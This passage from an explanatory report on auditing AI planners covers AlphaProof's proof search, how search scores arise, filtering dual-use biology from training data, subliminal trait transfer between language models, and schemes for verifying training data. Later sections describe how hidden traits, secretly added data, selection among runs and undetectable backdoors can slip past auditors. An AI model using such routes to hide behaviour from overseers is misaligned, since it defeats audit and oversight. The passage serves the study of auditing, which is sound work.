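The researchers also removed parts of their program one at a time. Performance fell substantially when the program kept only the most likely hypothesis, and when random actions replaced the language model's function. It was worst when they removed the search and let the language model choose each action from the list of hypotheses. Knowledge helped in both the belief and the guidance, but the program still needed the search to use it well. As in the earlier study, the test homes followed common sense. A language model helped generate the tasks, and the researchers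 placed the objects using commonsense assumptions.

In this program, outside knowledge also enters through the goal. An auditor could confirm that the plan suits a party with cups and crisps, but she couldn't tell from the search record whether the person wanted crisps.

### AlphaProof's training and search

In July 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) announced that two of its systems had together solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver-medal score. AlphaProof, which solved three of them, searches for proofs in Lean, the language LeanPlan uses to prove its heuristics admissible. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how AlphaProof works.

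A state in this search lists what the prover may assume and what it still has to prove. An action is a *tactic*, a short command that changes the state. For example, a tactic can split the goal "P and Q" into two goals, P and Q. Lean runs each tactic and rejects any that fail.

A network with 3 billion parameters supplies both the policy prior and the value function. It learned from human work and from its own proofs.

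| Stage | Data | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | About 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of code and mathematical text | Public sources |
| Fine-tuning | About 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library | Written by people |
| Practice problems | About 80 million statements in Lean | Translated by a language model from about 1 million problems in ordinary language |
| Practice solutions | Proofs and disproofs that Lean accepted | Found by AlphaProof |

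AlphaZero can generate all its training games from one starting position. Mathematics has no such starting position, so AlphaProof needs a supply of problems, and people's choice of problems influences what it practises. During practice, 10% of each training batch still consists of human proofs from Mathlib, and the other 90% comes from AlphaProof's own results. Diplodocus, the Diplomacy program, likewise kept its human policy as a reference while it trained against itself.

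Each tactic costs 1, and the value function estimates how many are still needed. If a goal splits into two parts that need three and eight tactics, the value is −8, because AlphaProof counts only the longest branch. The proof needs both parts, so the search concentrates on the one that looks harder. Elsewhere it chooses tactics with AlphaZero's rule, after converting each value V into a score:

Q = γ^(−V − 1)

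With γ = 0.9, a goal that needs one more tactic scores 1 and a goal that needs eight scores 0.9⁷, or about 0.48.

The search also raises each prior to the power 1/τ, where the setting τ controls how strongly the priors favour some tactics over others. With τ = 2, priors of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.95 and 0.32, so the favoured tactic has three times the weight of the other instead of nine times.

### What the proof checker guarantees

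Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, receives only a statement and a proof, so the network's scores and training data can't affect whether it accepts the proof. Anyone who trusts the kernel and the axioms can therefore rely on the result without knowing what guided the search.

The final check has to be separate from the search. While AlphaProof works on one goal, its software temporarily marks the other goals as proved, using a special axiom that can prove any statement. After the search, the standard version of Lean checks the whole proof again, and another check confirms that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

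A system with such a checker can guess freely, because a wrong guess may waste time but can't lead to a false proof. AlphaProof's Olympiad run is an example. Some of the problems require an answer as well as a proof, such as finding all functions with a certain property. For each of these, Hubert and colleagues used another language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to propose 500 answers. AlphaProof then spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each one. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to the first problem and 98% for the second, but only 7% for the sixth. The correct answer was among the guesses every time.

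The kernel can't check whether the Lean statement means the same as the original problem. When Hubert and colleagues tested their automatic translator on 50 Olympiad problems, it got 60% right at the first attempt. A wrong translation does little harm in training, because AlphaProof can still learn from proving or disproving it. In the competition, a wrong translation could have led AlphaProof to a valid proof of the wrong statement, so experts translated the problems by hand. On the first day, they didn't manage to translate the fifth problem.

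The kernel's check also doesn't show whether AlphaProof worked out a proof or reproduced it from its training data. Hubert and colleagues removed all Lean code from the pretraining data, but acknowledge that the text may have included ordinary-language solutions to old competition problems. Such solutions would make the scores on those problems less impressive, but the proofs would still be valid. The 2024 problems are a better test of ability because DeepMind stopped the main training before their release.

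### Proofs that the search never tries

The prior still determines which proof AlphaProof finds. Suppose it has to show that for every number n there is a larger prime. Hubert and colleagues give the example of a tactic that defines p as the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, where n! is the product of all the numbers from 1 to n. If p were at most n, it would divide both n! and n! + 1, and therefore their difference, 1, which is impossible. So p is larger than n.

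The prover has to introduce n! + 1 itself, because the goal doesn't mention it. Lean would also accept n² + 1, 7n or any other expression, but most of these don't help prove the goal. Textbooks have used versions of this argument since Euclid, so a network trained on mathematical text is likely to suggest n! + 1. The product of all primes up to n, plus 1, works just as well. The kernel accepts both proofs, and AlphaProof's guidance determines which one it finds first.

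In chess, AlphaZero can list all the legal moves, so it eventually tries even one with a tiny prior. AlphaProof can't do this because the number of possible tactics is unlimited. It draws a fixed number of suggestions from the network at each new state, and draws more if the search keeps returning there. If the network suggests the crucial tactic once in 1,000 draws and the draws are independent, 100 draws will miss it about 90% of the time, but 5,000 will miss it less than 1% of the time. If the rate is one in a million, 5,000 draws will miss it 99.5% of the time. A tactic that the network never suggests is never added to the tree, so it doesn't appear in the search record.

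There is good evidence that the guidance limits what the search can find. After training, AlphaProof solved about 30% of the historical Olympiad problems with just 300 simulations per problem. Earlier versions of the network couldn't reach that level under the same Lean rules, even with far more search.

When a long search fails to solve a problem, AlphaProof further trains the network that guides its search, using hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem generated by a language model. Each of its three proofs in the 2024 Olympiad took two to three days of this process. The next table gives the results on 258 older Olympiad problems. A TPU is one of Google's AI chips.

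| Method | Average computation per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 TPU minutes | 33.2% |
| Search | 12 TPU hours | 43.7% |
| Extra training on variants | 50 TPU days | 53.9% |
| Extra training on variants | 500 TPU days | 58.3% |

AlphaProof solved about ten percentage points more of the problems with 360 times as much search. Extra training raised the share solved by another ten to fifteen points, but it also used at least 100 times as much computation, so better guidance may not account for all of that gain.

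With the most training, AlphaProof solved about 76% of the number theory problems and 73% of the algebra problems, but only 20% of those in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. The automatic translator was also weakest in combinatorics, where 33% of its translations were correct, compared with 77% in number theory and 81% in algebra. Poorer practice problems may have left AlphaProof with poorer guidance in combinatorics, although the subject may also be harder to handle in Lean.

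If AlphaProof fails to find a proof, that is only weak evidence that none exists. For example, it solved neither of the combinatorics problems in the 2024 Olympiad, though both have solutions.

### Why there is no proof checker for cups

AlphaProof learned from a great deal of outside data, but whether a statement has a proof depends only on the axioms. Someone with unlimited time could check all possible proofs in order of length and eventually find any proof that exists. In a household task, however, even unlimited computation would not be enough to work out where a family keeps its cups from a floor plan and the rules for opening cupboards.

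An auditor of the household planner can still confirm that every action was legal and that the program updated its probabilities correctly after each observation. But the initial probabilities don't follow from the supplied model, so she has to compare them with real homes.

The closest thing to a final proof check is the goal test, in which the program confirms that the apple is in the fridge. This test comes after the robot has acted and covers only what the goal mentions. In one run that Zhao and colleagues count as a success, the robot opens the fridge, takes out a chicken and puts it in the microwave, leaving the fridge open. In another, it puts an apple in the fridge and closes the door. The goal didn't require closing the door, but the worked example in their printed prompt for choosing actions ends the same way. So the language model may have learned to close fridges from its training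 text or from the prompt.

### Where a score comes from

Sharon divides the scores in Tree of Thoughts searches, where a language model proposes the steps as text, into three classes.

| Type of score | How the program gets it | What an auditor can recompute |
|---|---|---|
| Learned evaluation | Asks a language model or another trained network how promising a state is | The conversion from the answer to a number |
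| Thought probability | Multiplies the probabilities that the language model gave to the steps so far | The product, if the log includes the probabilities |
| External function | Runs a simulator, a program or a formal tool | The whole score |

AlphaProof's value function is a learned evaluation. The LeanPlan heuristic for lifts is an external function, because anyone with the code can recompute its scores. None of the Tree of Thoughts systems in Sharon's survey computes its heuristic from an explicit model of the task. Those that use exact computation use it to check steps or finished solutions. Similarly, in AlphaProof, Lean checks the tactics and proofs while a network estimates the remaining distance.

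A thought's probability measures how likely the language model was to write that text. Sharon notes that this is only assumed to be a guide to success. Multiplying the probabilities also favours short chains of reasoning. Two steps with a probability of 0.8 each score 0.64, while five such steps score 0.33, even if the longer chain is closer to the solution.

A score that an auditor can recompute may still contain outside knowledge. Tang and colleagues estimate values by running a program in an explicit model, but a language model wrote the program and guessed where the objects are. Sharon's classes describe how a search obtains a score, so the auditor still has to find out what the score depends on.

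How a model's answer is converted into a number can also affect the search. In one Tree of Thoughts system, the model labels each state "sure", "maybe" or "impossible" according to whether it can lead to a solution, and the program converts these labels to 2, 1 and 0. Other systems prompt the model for a probability of success, p. To use p in A*, the program must convert it into a heuristic value h, and Sharon gives two formulas for this, 1/p − 1 and −log p. Suppose state A has g = 3 and p = 0.5, while state B has g = 1 and p = 0.1. A* expands the state with the lower g + h first, so it starts with A under the first formula (4 against 10) but with B under the second, using natural logarithms (3.30 against 3.69).

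| Formula for h | f for state A | f for state B | Expanded first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/p − 1 | 4.0 | 10.0 | A |
| −log p | 3.7 | 3.3 | B |

The language model's answers are the same in both rows, so the log has to include the formula. It should also include the full prompt, the answer, the score, the model version and the sampling settings. Some services also return the probability of each token in the answer. An auditor can then reproduce every calculation the search made after receiving the answers.

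She still wouldn't know why the language model gave a particular answer. With access to the same language model, she can repeat the question to see how much the answers vary, or change the prompt. If deleting the strawberry example changes the apple's probable locations, the prompt contributed to the belief. If the locations stay the same, the language model probably learned from its training text that apples belong in the fridge, but she can't tell from the log which text.

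Even these experiments require continued access to the language model. Zhao and colleagues updated their code in February 2024 for a newer version of OpenAI's API. Companies also withdraw old models, and their customers usually can't keep a copy. An auditor might then have a complete log of the questions and answers but be unable to ask the model new questions.

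## Training data under audit: what filters and records can establish

An auditor who can no longer query a network may still be able to examine its training data. The developer might tell her that a filter removed every document on some subject, or that the network was trained only on one particular dataset. The main experiments on such claims use language models and small image classifiers. None trains a value function for search, so applying their results to planners is an inference, safer in some cases than in others.

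### A filter that kept a subject out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch to test whether filtering the training data can keep a model ignorant of a subject. They chose dual-use biology, which has peaceful uses but could also help someone make a weapon. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens.

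The filter first flagged every document that contained at least two words from a list another language model had compiled from texts on the subject. A small classifier then predicted which of the flagged documents were about the subject. In the final phase of training, the word list flagged 9.36% of the documents and the classifier cleared nearly half of those, so the filter removed 4.96%. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

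The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general knowledge. On the filtered subject, they scored at chance when they had to rate each possible answer on its own. A model can often guess multiple-choice answers without knowing the subject. In the original test, always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, against 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone.

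O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject, and the models resisted through 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of text about it. Models that had learned the subject and then been trained to suppress it relearned it much sooner, and even further training on unrelated Wikipedia text undid the suppression. An auditor could therefore train a network briefly on unrelated data and check whether a fact comes back. If it does, the network had it all along. The same test might work on a value network, though the experiments covered only language models.

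A training filter can't stop a model from using a fact that someone supplies later. The researchers had a language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Similarly, a language model that had never read about hospitals could still put Ana first in the lift if the state description identified her as a surgeon on call. The developer has to control what the heuristic receives during the search as well as what it learned in training.

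### Facts that no single document states

A filter removes documents that state a fact, but the remaining documents may imply it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 on distances between cities, such as 16,900 km between Sydney and "City 50337", their label for Paris. No document identified the city, but its location can be worked out from the distances. The distance from Sydney places it on a circle around Sydney. The distance from a second city leaves at most two possible points, and a third distance normally determines which is right.

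The model was trained on about 5,000 distances for each of five unnamed cities. It then named the right city 56% of the time, without any distances in the prompt and without writing out its reasoning. It could also often pick out a typical local food, which requires working out the country first. The other four tasks involved other kinds of hidden fact.

| Training data | Hidden fact | Result with GPT-3.5 |
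|---|---|---|
| Distances to known cities | Which city it is | Named correctly 56% of the time |
| Single coin flips | How biased the coin is | Answers showed whether the coin had a bias of 0.7 or 0.8 in 22 of 24 trained models |
| Inputs and outputs of 19 functions | Each function's formula | Wrote most of the simple formulas, but struggled with more complex ones |
| Outputs of two unnamed functions, mixed together | Which two functions they are | Better than the baseline, but poor |
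| Whether sums of hidden ones and zeros are odd or even | Each hidden digit | Gave the right digit a probability of 80% on average |

Telling a coin with a bias of 0.7 from one with a bias of 0.8 at 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so the model must have combined information from many documents. Putting up to 200 of the training examples in the prompt of a model that hadn't been trained on them worked less well in every task. This suggests that the trained model inferred the hidden facts during training rather than recalling examples when it answered.

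Drexler had warned that an auditor must count what a system can deduce from its inputs, and this is a small example of the problem. Its practical importance is less clear. Treutlein and colleagues designed their datasets to make the facts deducible, and they call models' ability to infer them unreliable. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they tried with both, and current models are far stronger than either. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports a related ability, in which language models use facts stated in earlier training data to explain examples given later.

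The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues are counterevidence. They had learned general biology but didn't infer enough of the missing facts to beat chance when rating answers one at a time. However, they were small, and nobody had arranged the remaining text to contain the clues.

A value function can probably learn information that was removed from its training data if the outcomes still reflect it. Learning a state's value from single outcomes is almost the same task as learning a coin's bias from single flips. Suppose a developer removes all job titles from a lift's logs before training a network on them. The network may still learn that passenger 17 often travels to the operating theatre at night and that delays on those trips lead to worse outcomes. It can then score her trips differently without any label identifying her as a surgeon.

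### Traits that travel in unrelated data

A filter can fail even when the remaining documents imply nothing about the subject. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported an effect they called *subliminal learning*. In the set-up described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), researchers instruct one language model, the teacher, to display a trait, such as an obsession with cats, while it continues lists of numbers. They then train a second model, the student, on those numbers, which never mention the trait. The student sometimes develops the same trait.

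Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, repeated this with a 7-billion-parameter model. The model originally named the cat as its favourite animal in 3.1% of its answers. That share rose to 91.1% after training on numbers from a teacher that preferred cats, but was 2.9% after training on numbers from a teacher without the preference. Cloud and colleagues had filtered their data for references to the animal, but a list of numbers contains no words for such a filter to remove.

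The usual explanation relies on the teacher and the student starting from the same weights. Suppose a toy network has one adjustable weight w, a task output of 2w and a meaningless extra output of 3w. Both copies start at w = 1. Training on the task moves the teacher to w = 2, which raises its task output from 2 to 4 and its extra output from 3 to 6. The student learns only to produce the 6, but this also moves it to w = 2, so its task output becomes 4 too. If the student's extra output were −3w instead, it would have to move to w = −2 to produce the 6, and its task output would become −4.

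Cloud and colleagues proved a general version for a single small training step. Let d be the change that training makes to the teacher's weights. For any input, an output that has nothing to do with the task then changes by about J · d, where J lists how strongly that output depends on each weight. The student still has the original weights. One step of gradient descent towards the teacher's new output changes them by

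Δ = η · Jᵀ · (J · d)

where η is a positive constant. Multiplying the two changes together gives

d · Δ = η · ‖J · d‖²

which is never negative. The student may move at right angles to the teacher, but never in the opposite direction. If the teacher's step went straight downhill on its task, the student's step either improves the task too or leaves it unchanged, to a first approximation. This holds whatever the input was.

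### A network that learned digits from noise

The experiment closest to training a value network on another network's outputs uses handwritten digits. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated it with 100 pairs of small networks. Each network has ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three extra outputs that mean nothing. The teacher learned from 50,000 images of digits, using only its ten digit outputs. The student started from the same random weights as the teacher. Trained only on random noise, it learned to reproduce just the teacher's three extra outputs. It then recognised 55% of real digits on average.

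The theorem covers only one small step, and training takes many, so Kitkana and Arora compared each step of the student's training with the direction that would most improve digit recognition. The two were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but the cosine was positive on 78% of the steps. When they removed the part of each step that helped with digits, the student reproduced the three outputs just as well but recognised digits only at chance level.

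| Student network | Digits recognised |
|---|---|
| Kitkana and Arora: same starting weights as the teacher | 55.3% |
| Kitkana and Arora: same start, with the helpful part of each step removed | 10.1% |
| Li and colleagues: same starting weights as the teacher | 75.2% |
| Li and colleagues: different starting weights | 9.5% |
| Li and colleagues: same start, but training changes only the weights of the extra outputs | 8.4% |
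| Li and colleagues: no training on the teacher's outputs | 8.4% |

Li and colleagues used a smaller network with one hidden layer, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the others. They found that random noise transferred the ability better than real images of digits. An auditor who searched the student's training file would find images of random noise, each with three numbers.

A file of chess positions and scores, such as the Leela Chess Zero scores used to train Stockfish's networks, has a similar form. Suppose two chess networks start from the same weights. One learns from human games, and the other learns to reproduce some of the first network's outputs on random positions. By analogy with the digits, the second network could pick up human habits even though its training file contains no human games. The theorem covers value networks because it applies to any network that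 learns by small gradient steps. It is not known how large the effect would be after a full training run.

### Whether a different start closes the channel

Different starting weights completely blocked the effect in the small classifiers, which suggests an easy safeguard. The evidence from language models is less clear-cut. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters, then trained students on its answers to unrelated questions. A student built on the same base model as the teacher improved from 27.3% to as much as 59.8%, while one built on a different base model scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for a control.

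Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found weaker transfer between models that shared neither starting weights nor training data, and even between models of different designs. They trained many students on filtered numbers from teachers with a favourite animal, then counted the students that gave that animal a higher probability than any control student did.

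| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| A Pythia model and an OLMo model, which differ in design | 14% | 2.5 points |

The effect also appeared when training adjusted all the student's weights, so it isn't limited to LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights.

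When the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, teacher-student pairs with the same starting weights had no consistent advantage. Those probabilities include the one for "bear", even if the text never mentions a bear. Leaving the animal names out of the calculation cut the transfer sharply. A developer who filters only the text would miss this route.

Sometimes the effect was carried simply by how often each number occurred. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only these frequencies. In three Pythia models, students still acquired 40% to 92% of the original effect, but in OLMo models they acquired at most 36%. An auditor could look for such a signal by comparing the frequencies with those from an ordinary model, but she wouldn't know what it meant.

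A fresh random start therefore makes the channel much weaker in these tests but does not always close it. All the models Tang and colleagues tested had already been trained on large amounts of text, which may have given them similar internal structures. A value network that starts from random weights has had no such training, so the small classifiers are probably a better guide to it.

### Learning from scores alone

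Dubiński and colleagues tested a numerical function, which is closer to a heuristic's scores than a preference for animals is. They trained a language model to predict the outputs of a small random network with 420 parameters that turns four numbers into four others. This model, the teacher, then wrote lists of words and answered general questions. The researchers removed all digits and any words connected with the task from this text before training a student model on it.

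The student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in the outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher. The best linear formula explained 27%, so the student had learned at least part of the function's nonlinear shape. It needed the teacher's probabilities to do this. A student that received only the words learned to answer with four numbers, but its predictions were no better than chance. The researchers acknowledge that the task was artificial and that they chose training settings that strengthen the effect.

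In Kim and Choi (2026), *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, a student model learns only from scores, without receiving the teacher's text or probabilities. The student writes lists of invented words or numbers, and a judge model scores each list. The judge is a copy of the student's base model with a preference for one animal. In 17 of 48 combinations of model, animals and type of list, the student's own preference moved measurably towards the judge's animal.

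The shifts were small, with a typical one making the name of the judge's animal about 7% more likely, relative to another animal's name, than in a matching run with a different judge. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from another family of models. Of the language-model experiments, this one most resembles learning from another network's values, because the student receives one number for each attempt. The closest result for policy priors is in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), which reports that the channel also exists for policies that choose actions.

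Researchers have begun to look for the hidden traits directly. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces a preference for cats to a single direction in the network's activations. Removing that direction when producing the training data prevented the transfer. Dubiński and colleagues found that one such direction reproduced only a narrower form of the skills they studied. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) tries to describe the hidden effects in words. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies an acquired trait without the training data, by comparing the change in the student's weights with directions that stand for particular words. A value network for lifts has no words, so an auditor would first need another way to specify what she was looking for.

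### Showing that nothing else went in

All this assumes that the auditor has the real training data, but she may have only the developer's description of it. She can show that a document was included with evidence about that document alone, but to show that nothing else was included, she needs evidence about everything the developer might have used, including documents she has never heard of.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, offer methods for both. For inclusion, they use the fact that a network briefly does better on text it has just seen. The loss measures how badly a network predicts a document. For a document d and a saved copy of the network with weights W, they compute

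M(d, W) = average loss on unseen documents − loss on d

In the experiments, this score was highest, on average, in the first copy of the network saved after it had trained on a document, and then fell. An auditor with copies from the whole run can therefore check that each part of the declared data was used when the developer says it was. Sampling 1% of the documents was enough to detect that a developer had secretly skipped as little as 5% of one part.

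An auditor can't use the inclusion test to find undeclared documents, because she needs to have a document to measure the network's loss on it. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes a developer who first trains a network on privately collected data and then on the approved dataset. Every approved document would still pass the test.

To rule this out, she has to account for the whole path from the starting weights to the finished network. In the scheme of Choi and colleagues, the developer hands over the data, the code and the saved copies. The auditor takes one copy, trains it on the next part of the data and compares her result with the developer's next copy. If W′ is the copy she starts from, W the developer's next copy and Ŵ her own, the error is

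‖Ŵ − W‖ divided by the average of ‖Ŵ − W′‖ and ‖W − W′‖

This can't be exactly zero in practice, because tiny differences in how the hardware rounds numbers affect the result. She has to accept any error below some threshold.

The starting weights matter too, since a developer could present a finished network as a random start. Choi and colleagues prevent this by calculating a number called a seed from the dataset:

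s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ r)

H is a cryptographic hash, a function that turns any file into a short, unpredictable code, and ∘ joins the codes together. The developer chooses r, a 32-bit number. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the documents. Changing a single character in the dataset changes both, so the developer can't easily design a false dataset that would produce a network they already have.

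Choi and colleagues tested this on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, with 18 saved copies. In one test they secretly added 5% of program code to one part of the training data. The inclusion test did not detect the addition, but retraining that part did. The auditor still has to choose an altered part to retrain. If she retrains three of the 18 parts at random and the developer added data to nine, she has about a 10% chance of missing all nine. If the developer added data to only one, she misses it 83% of the time. A large addition often leaves a visible jump in the weights that she can use to choose which part to retrain, but a modest one may not.

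The inclusion tests and the seed check take about 1.3% as much compute as the original training, not counting any retraining. Choi and colleagues don't claim that the scheme is secure. It can miss small additions to the training data and small direct changes to the weights. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which the program produces its data as it learns, so nobody can fix the dataset in advance. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) repeats this restriction and lists how to prove that a given dataset was not used in training as a subject for future research.

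That exclusion covers many of the value functions in this field, including AlphaZero's and DORA's. Repeating a self-play run is also hard because a tiny rounding difference can change one move, then the rest of the game, and then all the games that later networks play. An auditor would get a different network with roughly the same strength, so she would learn little from comparing weights. She could instead replay a sample of the logged games to check that the saved networks would have chosen those moves, and retrain on the logged games in stages. Choi and colleagues did not test this extension of their scheme.

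### The strongest case and what it leaves open

The Rubik's Cube shows how strong this evidence can be. A developer uses the rules to compute a table of exact distances for the corner pieces. She uses a hash of the table as the seed for the network's random starting weights, then trains the network only on the table. An auditor recomputes the table, derives the seed and repeats the whole run. The auditor's network matches the developer's to within the usual rounding error.

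The training data included no human solutions, no other network supplied scores, and no earlier training shaped the starting weights. The data therefore can't contain facts that the rules don't imply, and subliminal learning can't occur because there is no teacher. Outside knowledge can still enter by other routes, because people made choices that neither the rules nor the data determine.

| Choice | How it could carry outside knowledge | What the auditor can do |
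|---|---|---|
| Which states to train on | Lift tasks with most trips to the top floor make the heuristic more accurate there | Train again on a different mix of tasks |
| Architecture and inputs | A separate input for the first passenger on the list lets the network treat that passenger differently | Check the inputs against a list like AlphaGo Zero's, or retrain with a plainer design |
| Tuning, such as network size or when to stop | The developer keeps the settings that work best with real users | Ask for the records of all earlier experiments |
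| Which finished run to use | The developer keeps the run that best matches people's habits | Choose the random number herself |
| Small differences from the repeated run | A deliberate change could be small enough to pass as rounding error | Use the network from her own run |

The cube avoids the problem in the first row because its table contains every corner arrangement. Most planning domains allow unlimited tasks, and their rules don't specify which to practise on. Tuning can also have a large effect. In Diplomacy, longer self-play lowered the human-started program's score among SearchBots, so the choice of when to stop affected how well it played alongside human-like players.

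Selection among runs is the easiest of these choices to overlook, because each run on its own uses no outside data. Two DORA runs learned incompatible conventions from the same rules. Suppose a game has ten conventions with two options each, and every self-play run settles on one option for each at random. A developer who trains 1,024 programs has a 63% chance of getting at least one that learns all ten conventions people use. If the developer tries the programs out with human players and keeps the best, the chosen program contains outside knowledge that an auditor can't detect by repeating its run, because all its training games came from the rules.

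Like the choice among equal-cost plans, the choice among these 1,024 runs can convey information, up to 10 bits. In Choi and colleagues' scheme, the 32-bit number allows about 4.3 billion runs on the same dataset, so the choice could convey up to 32 bits, though in practice the cost of training limits how many runs a developer can try. The auditor can ask for a list of every run, but she again has to establish that nothing is missing.

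Testing the finished network more thoroughly can't fully replace these checks, because *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that a network can, in theory, have hidden behaviour that no efficient test can find, even for someone who has the weights and the training data. The auditor is safer if she picks the random number after the developer has fixed the code and settings, trains the network herself, and gives that network to the planner. The developer then can't choose among runs or make late changes to the weights. This may take little computing for a lift or a table of cube corners, but for a chess network like AlphaZero's she would need thousands of specialised chips, and she would still be using an architecture and settings that others chose.
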